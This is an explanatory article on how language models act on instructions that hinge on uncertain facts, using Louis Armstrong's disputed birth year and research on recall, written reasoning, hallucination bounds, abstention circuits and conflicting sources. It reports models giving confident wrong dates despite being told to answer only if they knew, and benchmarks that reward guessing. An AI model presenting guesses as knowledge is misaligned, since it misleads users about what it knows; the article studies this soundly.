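# How language models act on instructions that depend on facts they are unsure of

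## What an instruction that depends on an uncertain fact asks of a model

A conditional instruction tells a language model to do one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. The user's message sometimes contains everything the model needs to check the condition, but it often leaves out a fact that the model must recall from its training, look up, or guess. For example, someone compiling a catalogue might write "if the musician was born before 1901, file the entry under A, otherwise under B", and then ask for an entry on Louis Armstrong. The condition is "born before 1901", and the two possible actions, filing under A and filing under B, are called branches.

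Armstrong is hard to place. He gave his birth date as 4 July 1900, which would put him under A. But according to the Louis Armstrong House Museum's *When is Louis Armstrong's birthday?* (2017), the researcher Tad Jones later found a baptismal certificate in a New Orleans church that points strongly to 4 August 1901, which puts him under B. Jarrett (2019), in *Happy Birthday, Louis Armstrong!*, describes the church's entry as recording the baptism on 25 August of a boy born three weeks before. The 1900 date still appears in many jazz histories and reference books, and historians have argued over it. But a record made within weeks of the birth is better evidence than the word of a man who could only have learned the date from others, so B is very probably the right branch. The year mattered to Armstrong because in 1918, Jarrett notes, an eighteen-year-old could play in any club on Bourbon Street,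 while the law still treated a seventeen-year-old as a minor.

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) describes the prompts that companies deploy as dense with instructions like this. In customer service, a model may have to verify a buyer's membership level or an item's purchase date before it acts, and *TOD-ProcBench* (2025), a test of how well models follow such procedures, includes these checks among its conditions. An instruction closer to the Armstrong example appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions that the company places before conversations with its assistant. Claude may reproduce song lyrics first published before 1929, but it must rely on its own knowledge of the date, whatever the user says, and it "declines when it is unsure". That last clause is a fallback, an action for when the model cannot establish the condition.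 The catalogue instruction has no fallback, presumably because its author assumed that every musician's birth year was clearly documented.

### The steps of the task

To file Armstrong correctly, a model has to do five things:

1. Notice that the instruction applies. The user may have given it many messages earlier, and the request for an entry on Armstrong need not mention birth years at all.
2. Get the fact, here the year of birth.
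3. Test the condition. The year 1901 is not before 1901, so the answer is no, though only just.
4. Choose the branch that goes with that answer, which is B.
5. Say, or not say, that there was doubt.

A model can make a wrong-branch error, which means carrying out the action meant for the opposite case, if it misremembers the year, compares it incorrectly with 1901 or matches the result to the wrong letter. Two mistakes can also cancel out. A model that recalls 1900 and then applies the instruction backwards will correctly file Armstrong under B, so nobody will notice either mistake.

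There is some evidence that models test a condition and choose an output in separate operations. Thavarasa and Sukumar gave three small open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They could reverse the result of the test by altering the models' internal activity partway through the computation, without changing which word the rule paired with each result. But the number was in the prompt, so these models didn't have to recall a fact. The catalogue instruction requires a model to recall one before the test, and most of the uncertainty enters at that step.

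### Why a guess looks like knowledge

The catalogue's user gets back the same single letter whether the model could reliably recall the baptismal date, was uncertain between two years, or had no information about Armstrong and picked a branch anyway. An unflagged guess is a choice of branch based on a doubtful fact, made without telling the user about the doubt. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer or to choose a branch, for instance by replying "I don't know".

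A model asked to answer only if it knows may still guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM", an instruction conditional on the model's own knowledge. On three attempts the model returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Comparing the three replies shows that they are guesses, but any one of them alone looks like an ordinary answer.

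A wrong guess is even harder to detect when the date only decides between two actions. If the instruction had been to file people born in July or later under B and everyone else under A, the guess of 3 July would have put Kalai under B, which is correct even though the date was wrong. The other two guesses would have put him under A. With only two options, a wrong fact often leads to the right action by luck, so a user who finds the filing correct has learned little about whether the model knew the date.

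### Probabilities, samples and confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software that runs the model usually picks one at random, favoring likelier tokens, which is called sampling. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts text well. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without a document or a search. The process doesn't stop when a fact is missing, so a model asked for a date that isn't in its parametric knowledge will produce one anyway unless the tokens for "I don't know" are likely enough.

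Suppose that a model asked for Armstrong's year of birth gives probability 0.3 to 1900 and 0.7 to 1901, figures invented for illustration. If the software samples answers in proportion to these probabilities, the model will answer 1900 about three times in ten. A user who gave the catalogue instruction afresh each day would find Armstrong under A on roughly three days out of ten and under B on the rest, and no single reply would show that the others differed.

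A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to that answer. Researchers can read this from the token probabilities, if the company that runs the model discloses them, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses to each question and set the threshold at more than half correct among those they could grade. A third method is to ask the model how sure it is, and its reply is called verbal confidence. These measures can disagree. For example, a model that answers 1900 in three of ten samples may still report 95% certainty when asked.

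Confidence is useful to the extent that it matches accuracy, and this match is called calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) traces the idea to a 1982 paper by the statistician Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster's 70% forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they cover. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers taken together. If a model answers that Armstrong was born in 1901 with a confidence of 0.7, that confidence is well or badly calibrated only as part of a large set of answers given with the same confidence. Even when the set is well calibrated, three in ten of its answers will be wrong.

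Training fits a model's token probabilities to what texts say, and many texts can repeat the same error. If many reference books still give the old date of 1900, a model may lean towards it because of that repetition, even if its training data also included a clear account of the baptismal record.

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. Once it has written down a date, it can use that date when generating the text that follows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies until they could give everyone's month of birth without error. The models still failed to say whether the month was an even one unless they wrote the month down first. For the catalogue, a line such as "born 4 August 1901, so not before 1901" also gives the user, if they can see it, something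 to check besides a letter.

### When doubt about the fact matters

A model can be very unsure of a fact and still have no reason to doubt the branch. What counts is how much of the uncertainty lies on each side of the line that the instruction draws. The probability that the condition holds is the sum of the probabilities of all the values that satisfy it:

P(condition) = Σ P(v), taken over every value v that satisfies the condition.

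If a model assigns probability 0.3 to Armstrong being born in 1900 and 0.7 to 1901, then P(condition) is 0.3 for "before 1901", because only 1900 qualifies. For "before 1950" both years qualify, and the sum is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. The birth year is still uncertain, but the condition certainly holds. The same is true of an instruction about musicians born in the summer, since the rival dates fall in July and August. Sources also disagree about when the certificate was discovered. The Louis Armstrong House Museum says the mid-1980s and Jarrett says 1988, but Armstrong died in 1971, so on either date it was found after his death.

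The number of competing values is therefore a poor guide to the risk. SNAC's *Armstrong, Louis, 1901-1971*, an entry in an archival database, notes that some sources put his birth in 1898. Shifting 0.05 of the model's belief from 1900 to 1898 would add a third candidate but leave the probability of "before 1901" at 0.3. The shift would matter only for an instruction with a cutoff between 1898 and 1900.

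The sum can also favor a different branch from the single most likely value. Another model might assign probabilities of 0.4 to 1901, 0.35 to 1900 and 0.25 to 1898. The probability of "before 1901" is then 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6, so A is more likely to be correct by the model's own estimates. But if the model picks the most likely year, 1901, before testing the condition, it will file Armstrong under B, because it has discarded the probabilities of the other two years.

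Sampling the year also makes the model less accurate. Suppose the model gives the same probabilities as before, 0.3 and 0.7, in many similar cases, and that they are calibrated. If it always takes the more likely branch, it will be right 70% of the time. If it instead draws a year at random according to those probabilities and acts on it, it will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Whether 70% is good enough to act on, or whether the model should stop and ask, depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

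### Where the doubt comes from

The probabilities do not reveal why a model is unsure, and the reason affects what would help.

The model may never have learned the fact. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from other people's. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its first stage of training. The bound holds in a simplified setting, and later training can teach a model to abstain. For an obscure trumpeter, the model may have little to go on beyond when similar trumpeters tended to be born. That may be enough to judge whether the trumpeter was born before 1950, but not whether the trumpeter was born before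 1901. A search would help if someone has published the date.

A model may also have learned a fact but be unable to produce it readily. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as recalled only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without written reasoning or similar computation before answering. The recall test was demanding, because two of the questions ran in reverse, from the answer back to the subject. Still, the results suggest that a strong model's wrong answer about a documented musician is often a failure of recall, which reasoning before answering may fix without new information.

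Sources disagree about Armstrong's birth year, which makes it a case of knowledge conflict. The term also covers disagreement between a source and the model's parametric knowledge. More searching may not settle the conflict, because a search will turn up both dates. Such conflicts are common. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data*, compared public databases that describe the same people, places and works, and found conflicting values for about 45% of the attributes. Many of these conflicts would not change which branch of an instruction a model follows. In 43% of cases the databases differed only in format or precision, as when one gave 28 October 1886 for the Statue of Liberty and another just 1886. Plain errors made up 12%. The conflict over the statue's height could change the branch, since one database had 93 and another about 46,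 and an instruction with a threshold of 60 would sort the statue differently depending on which value the model used.

An answer that was right at a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, can be wrong by the time someone asks. Outdated values accounted for 13% of the conflicts that Liu and colleagues found. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic included in its instructions for Claude 4.6 that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff. The best evidence for a fact can also change when the fact itself does not, as happened with Armstrong's birth year. A model trained only on books from the 1970s would have had good reason to choose A.

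Finally, a model may be unsure about the present situation, such as today's date or the user's age. Training data can't supply these facts, so the model has to get them from the conversation or the system around it. Anthropic leaves a slot in Claude's instructions for the current date and time. Age is harder to establish because users may not state it or may lie about it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signs such as the user's stated age and the hours at which they are active. When the estimate is not confident or the information is incomplete, ChatGPT applies the safer settings meant for teenagers. Adults given these settings by mistake can confirm their age with a selfie.

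## How a model recalls the fact, and how recall fails

To test whether a musician was born before 1901, a model needs the musician's year of birth. If the user has not given it and the model cannot search, the year has to come from the model's weights. The model has to reconstruct the year from the name each time, because the weights contain no readable table of musicians. This reconstruction can fail even when the weights encode the right year.

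### From a name to a date

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to describe how these parts supply a fact. When a model completes the sentence "Louis Armstrong was born in", early attention layers combine "Louis" and "Armstrong" at the last token of the name, so that this position represents the person and not just a surname. The feed-forward parts of the next layers then work like a lookup table with the person as the key, adding whatever training has associated with him, perhaps his trade, his city and his year of birth. A late attention layer uses "was born in" to pick out the year.

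Zucchet and colleagues also studied how this mechanism forms. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, birthplace and university. The models first learned which dates and places were common overall. They then hit a long plateau before they began to attach particular dates to particular people, and the plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The researchers suspected that attention was learning to look back at the name during the plateau. To check, they gave a fresh model the attention patterns of a trained one, and the plateau disappeared. So a model seems to need a working route from names to facts before it can store many facts. In these biographies the name always came before the date, and the route runs in that direction.

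### Stored but out of reach

A wrong year can therefore mean that the model never stored the right one or that it failed to recall it this time, and the answer looks the same either way. In the study of 13 models described earlier, Calderon and colleagues separated the two cases by varying how much help the model got. One of their questions was which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis).

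In the storage test the model saw the passage that leads up to the fact, and in the recall test it saw only the question. They ran the recall test with and without written reasoning, which let them sort nearly all the facts into five groups:

| Is the fact stored? | Can the model recall it? | Name of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, without reasoning | Direct recall |
| Yes | Only with reasoning | Recall with thinking |
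| Yes | No | Recall failure |
| No | Only with reasoning | Inference without encoding |
| No | No | Encoding failure |

With reasoning, the share of facts that the strongest models could not recall fell from roughly 30% to 11–12%. Size helped mainly with storage. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, while the one with 27 billion failed to store 23%. But recall failures became more common as the models grew, because larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall. For GPT-5.2, over 70% of the errors were on facts that the model had stored.

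These failures are more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues used page views to measure rarity and compared the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as large a share of the facts from the least visited pages (94.5%) as from the most visited (99.5%). But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most visited.

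Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when it reversed that order. The difficulty disappeared when the researchers offered four answers to choose from. They conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions but failed to produce the answer. This is plausible, but multiple choice may also let a model avoid recalling the fact in reverse. If asked which of four bands played its first gig at a particular club, it can recall where each band first played, which is the easier direction, and choose the one that matches.

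Their general explanation is that recall suffers when a question departs from the conditions under which the model learned the fact. This fits the results on reversed questions well, but it fits less well with their finding that questions close to Wikipedia's wording were no easier than natural rephrasings. Unfamiliar phrasing does not seem to be what makes rare facts hard to recall.

The direction of the request matters for the catalogue. An entry on Armstrong requires recalling a date from a name, which is the easier direction. "List every trumpeter born before 1901" requires recalling names from dates, and a model may leave out people whose birth years it would give correctly if asked about them by name. The study is only indirect evidence about birth years, however, because none of its facts came from the opening sentences of articles, where Wikipedia normally gives a person's date of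 birth.

### What written reasoning adds

Writing out steps helps a model answer a question that combines two facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning also helps with one-hop questions, which need a single fact and so have no steps to write out. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B, and drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, most of them one-hop. With reasoning on, the models answered more of the questions correctly at least once. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, the number nearly doubled. Questions labeled as complex gained no more than simple ones.

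Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation, whatever the reasoning contains. A model runs through all its layers once for every token it writes, and each run can build on the results of earlier ones. To isolate this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank.

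In one of their cases, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The reasoning contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to run a search the model couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 with the repeated filler sentence. If an instruction had treated people inducted before 2019 differently, the extra computation would have changed which part of the instruction the model followed, and a reader would have found no explanation in the reasoning.

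The other part of the benefit comes from related facts that the model writes down while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then removed the statement of the answer from the list and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off, and it answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length, the model named the seventh king.

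The study attributes most of the gain to these related facts. That seems right for its main measure, which is whether any of many attempts produces a correct answer. But a user normally sees only one attempt, and filler did surprisingly well on a single attempt. Elsewhere in the study, ordinary reasoning averages 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those averages cover the same questions, filler alone produced most of the single-attempt improvement.

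Priming can also do harm, because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so these gaps overstate the damage. The gap was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. An invented detail, such as a band that a trumpeter never played in, can still shift the recalled birth year towards the wrong decade. Keeping only the attempts in which the model recalled facts and all of them were true would have raised accuracy to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

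### Why a specific wrong date comes out

None of this explains why a model that fails to recall a birthday gives one anyway. DeepSeek-V3 did so three times for Adam Tauman Kalai, although it was told to answer only if it knew. To follow that instruction, the model has to assess its own knowledge, and the user didn't say what to do if it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues got a similar result with a question that needs no stored fact. They asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told the model to give just the number if it knew. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, which DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 found by spelling the word out.

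Models write replies piece by piece, which favors giving a date over "I don't know". Suppose that a model doesn't know someone's birthday and gives "I don't know" a probability of 10%, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 365 dates (invented figures). Each date then has a probability of about 0.25%, so "I don't know" is by far the most likely single reply. But the model starts by choosing only the first piece. If it writes dates one digit at a time, that choice is between "I" and the digits that can start a day of the month. About a third of all dates fall on the 10th to the 19th, so the digit 1 has a probability of about 30%, compared with 10% for "I". Once the model has written a 1, the only sensible continuation is a date.

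The model learns its even spread over dates during training. Zucchet and colleagues' models learned which dates were common long before they learned which person each date belonged to, so they could produce a plausible date for anyone. As soon as they began to store facts about particular people, they also started making overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors of this kind follow from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare producing statements with classifying them as valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a crude classifier, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Given a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, they prove that

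rate of producing errors ≳ 2 × rate of misclassifying statements.

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model classifies it well and seldom misspells. Birthdays don't follow patterns, so the classifier can do no better than chance on the birthday of a person whom the training data never mention. It misclassifies half the statements, and doubling that rate gives an error rate close to 1.

The next step is to estimate how often such people come up, and for this they use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, then roughly a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be ones that the sample did not contain. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for those people about as often as the text would, and will nearly always get them wrong. For facts that are random and unrelated to one another, the result, which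 holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

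The term δ leaves room for abstention. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly, and its δ would be so large that the bound would no longer require any errors. Training to predict text pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training can make the model less calibrated, so Kalai and colleagues do not consider such errors inevitable in a finished assistant.

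*Innovation* (2026) points out that the first version of this bound, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough, unless one also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others. That assumption is doubtful for facts about real people, since some people are far more likely to come up than others. The newer bound above assumes that the facts are random, and it does not cover every false statement. For example, models have often invented references to publications, even though most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way neural networks represent such facts.

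The bound concerns the date, so it implies less about a conditional instruction than it may seem to. If the answer is just A or B, there is only one wrong answer, so E is 1, the term 2/E is larger than any possible error rate, and the bound places no limit on the error rate. A companion result in the same paper shows that a calibrated model could get its errors down to about s/2 when each question has two equally likely answers, as one would expect if it tossed a coin for every unfamiliar name. If a catalogue's cutoff splits obscure musicians evenly, about half of the guesses would therefore be in the right place.

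This argument, that rare facts were never learned, is in some tension with Calderon and colleagues' finding that strong models have stored nearly all of them. Both can be true of different facts. Other sites copy even little-read Wikipedia articles, while the birthday in a local obituary may appear in the training data only once.

### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to stop them from making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing is therefore always the better strategy, even for a birthday, where a guess has only one chance in 365 of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

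They report a case in which this scoring ranks a less reliable model higher. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA, a larger set from which SimpleQA Verified is drawn, and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

They also tested a simple precaution on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. By their scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models lost accuracy as well, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the precaution for all four.

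This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Measuring that would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results. Some guessing would presumably remain under any rule, because a model can only abstain at the right moments if it has an internal signal that the fact is missing.

### The switch that a familiar name turns off

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) identified directions in models' internal activity that distinguish people and things the model can recall facts about from those it does not recognize. Anthropic researchers then traced how such a signal affects the reply in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts.

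Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model answered that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be on by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, so the model declines unless something suppresses them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name and a known answer became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered basketball. When the researchers artificially switched on the known-answer features while asking about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, in some cases chess.

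The switch can fail because it responds to the name in a question rather than the fact being asked for. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and that was enough to keep the model from declining. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model declined. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

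This problem would come up often in a catalogue of musicians. A bandleader's name can appear in thousands of reviews and sleeve notes that hardly ever mention a year of birth. The name would switch off the "can't answer" features, and the model would give a year typical of bandleaders of that style. An unfamiliar name leaves those features on, so the model is less likely to make up a year.

The researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete. They had to alter features very strongly to change the model's behavior, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. A later study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes a different order of events in ten other models, all open and with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It measured how strongly each internal component pushed the first word of the reply towards an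 answer or an abstention. The push to answer built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The components that favored abstention mostly acted after that, and were often too weak to reverse it. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer.

So declining looks like the default in Anthropic's model and a late correction in these ten. The difference may come from the models, the methods or the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody could answer from what was given, such as questions about the unknown future or about a passage with the key document missing. They did not study obscure facts that the model might have known. In both accounts, a model can have a usable signal that it lacks the answer and still give one. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened this signal by amplifying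 the abstaining components, unjustified answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

### How often frontier models get facts right

Closed-book tests measure recall by asking a model questions without giving it access to documents or search. The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis that asks difficult questions from a range of economically relevant fields. Its main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and abstentions count as zero. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were right barely more often than wrong.

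A year later Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The difference between these figures means that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which leaves about 9% on which it abstained or gave a partial answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same subtraction works for earlier results from Artificial Analysis and for those of Kalai and colleagues on SimpleQA:

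| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The two tests use different questions, so only rows from the same test are comparable. Fable 5.2 made half as many errors as Fable 5.1 but abstained about as often, so the improvement came from getting more facts right. Fable 5.2 failed to get 21% of the questions right, and it gave a wrong answer to more than half of those (12% of all questions). Opus 4.5, a much less knowledgeable model, abstained on slightly more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

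Artificial Analysis publishes this share of misses as a hallucination rate, which can mislead if read alone. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate, however little it knows, by declining nearly every question it can't answer. Given the catalogue instruction, such a model would rarely misfile a musician, but it might file few of them.

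## Facts on which sources disagree

A model may recall a fact easily and still be unsure of it, because it has learned more than one value for it. The same problem arises when a search returns documents that disagree.

### Two values in the weights

Because training fits a model's probabilities to what texts say, a much-repeated error can become the likelier answer. A simple case shows how strong this pull is. Suppose that a share q of the texts that state Armstrong's year of birth give 1900, that the rest give 1901, and that nothing earlier in a text hints at which it will be. If the model gives probability p to 1900, its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is

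loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The loss is smallest when p = q, so if three texts in ten give 1900, training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.3 for 1900, whichever year is true. Nine reference books that copied Armstrong's own statement count nine times as much as one article about the baptismal record. But a model can also learn from context that 1901 is more likely after a mention of the baptism.

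*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog post from around the start of 2025, tests OpenAI models on the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland. A 2016 GPS survey measured it at 1,611 meters, but some government websites still gave the older figure of 1,622. Completing a sentence about the height, a GPT-3.5 series model assigned a probability of 75.3% to the digits for 1,611 and 23.7% to those for 1,622. The later GPT-4o assigned 99.3% to the correct figure. In 500 attempts, it answered 1,611 494 times and 1,622 six times.

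The author then put "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the same sentence, and GPT-4o's probability for 1,622 meters rose from 0.7% to 67.9%. Suppose an instruction treated mountains above 1,615 meters differently, and the model sampled a height and acted on it. Adding this irrelevant remark would raise the model's chance of following the wrong branch from under 1% to about two in three. If the model always took the most likely token, it would act consistently, but with the bank balance in the prompt it would follow the wrong branch every time.

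Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ignored the bank balance and correctly described 1,622 as outdated. But when asked for a table of Australian states and their highest elevations, it entered 1,622. These models are old now, and one mountain is little evidence of how common such reversals are. The example does show that a model can produce the right value in one format and the wrong one in another, and a catalogue entry is more like the table than the conversation.

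### Five relations between documents

Developers often let a model search before it answers, partly to correct stale values like this one. The pages it finds may disagree for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (*DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, 2025) distinguished five cases and defined how an answer should handle each. They ran 458 queries through Google Search, and trained annotators assigned each set of results to a case.

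| Relation between the sources | Example | What the answer should do | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The *Titanic* sailed on "10th April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer plainly, without expressing doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | The biggest airport is King Fahd by area and Atlanta by passengers | Merge the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | The hot dog sausage comes from Frankfurt or from Vienna | Report both sides neutrally | 115 |
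| Outdated information | Same-sex marriage is legal in 35, 37 or 38 countries | Prefer the newer figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | A page gives the date of a television season's last episode as its release date | Discard the false value | 5 |

The queries came mostly from datasets known to produce conflicts, so these counts do not show how common each case is in ordinary searches.

Armstrong's birth year could belong to any of the last three rows. Historians have argued over it, and Cattan and colleagues place questions without a historical consensus under conflicting opinions. But many books that give 1900 were written before the baptismal record came to light, so their date is outdated and very probably false. The choice of category largely determines the answer, because the model should report both years if it treats the spread of dates as conflicting opinions, but give 1901 if it treats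 1900 as outdated or false.

Models are not very good at this choice. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 406 of the same queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the annotators' category 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing all publication dates from the search results made almost no difference. The researchers infer that models recognize outdated pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" or "as of". If so, a model could easily mistake an old page without such phrases for a current one.

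Khatri and colleagues also took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and planted a wrong value in one source. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52.1% of cases and found no conflict in 28.1%.

### Whether models report the disagreement

In 2024, models given two contradictory passages seldom mentioned the contradiction. For *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built 253 questions from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. For example, according to one passage, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, but according to another, only two do. The researchers graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions by hand. When the prompt contained only one of the passages, the models answered in line with it 83–98% of the time. When it contained both, only 2–10% of the answers gave the two values without favoring either.

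The best of these models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 10.4% to 43.8% when Hou and colleagues told it to watch for contradictions. Most of the gain came from obvious contradictions. It reached only 17.6% on those that took some reasoning to notice, such as a shipwreck's survivor count that conflicted with the numbers of people aboard and lost.

Newer models seem to do better, but it is hard to say by how much. In the 2025 study by Cattan and colleagues, models given a plain prompt handled the sources properly in 59–68% of cases. Telling them which of the five categories applied raised this by about 24 percentage points. Conflicting opinions were the hardest category. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 36.2% of these queries properly, and it typically erred by presenting only one view or leaning heavily towards one. When the sources agreed, or differed only because some were out of date, it tended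 to express needless doubt.

When Khatri and colleagues repeated this test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, 82.4% of its answers on conflicting opinions passed. They had switched off the model's written reasoning, but the grading probably explains more of the difference. Both teams used an AI model as the judge, and Khatri's team notes that theirs was more generous. Each judge agreed with human graders on about nine answers in ten, so neither figure is clearly more reliable. Telling the model the category still raised the pass rate in the repeat, but by only about 7 points.

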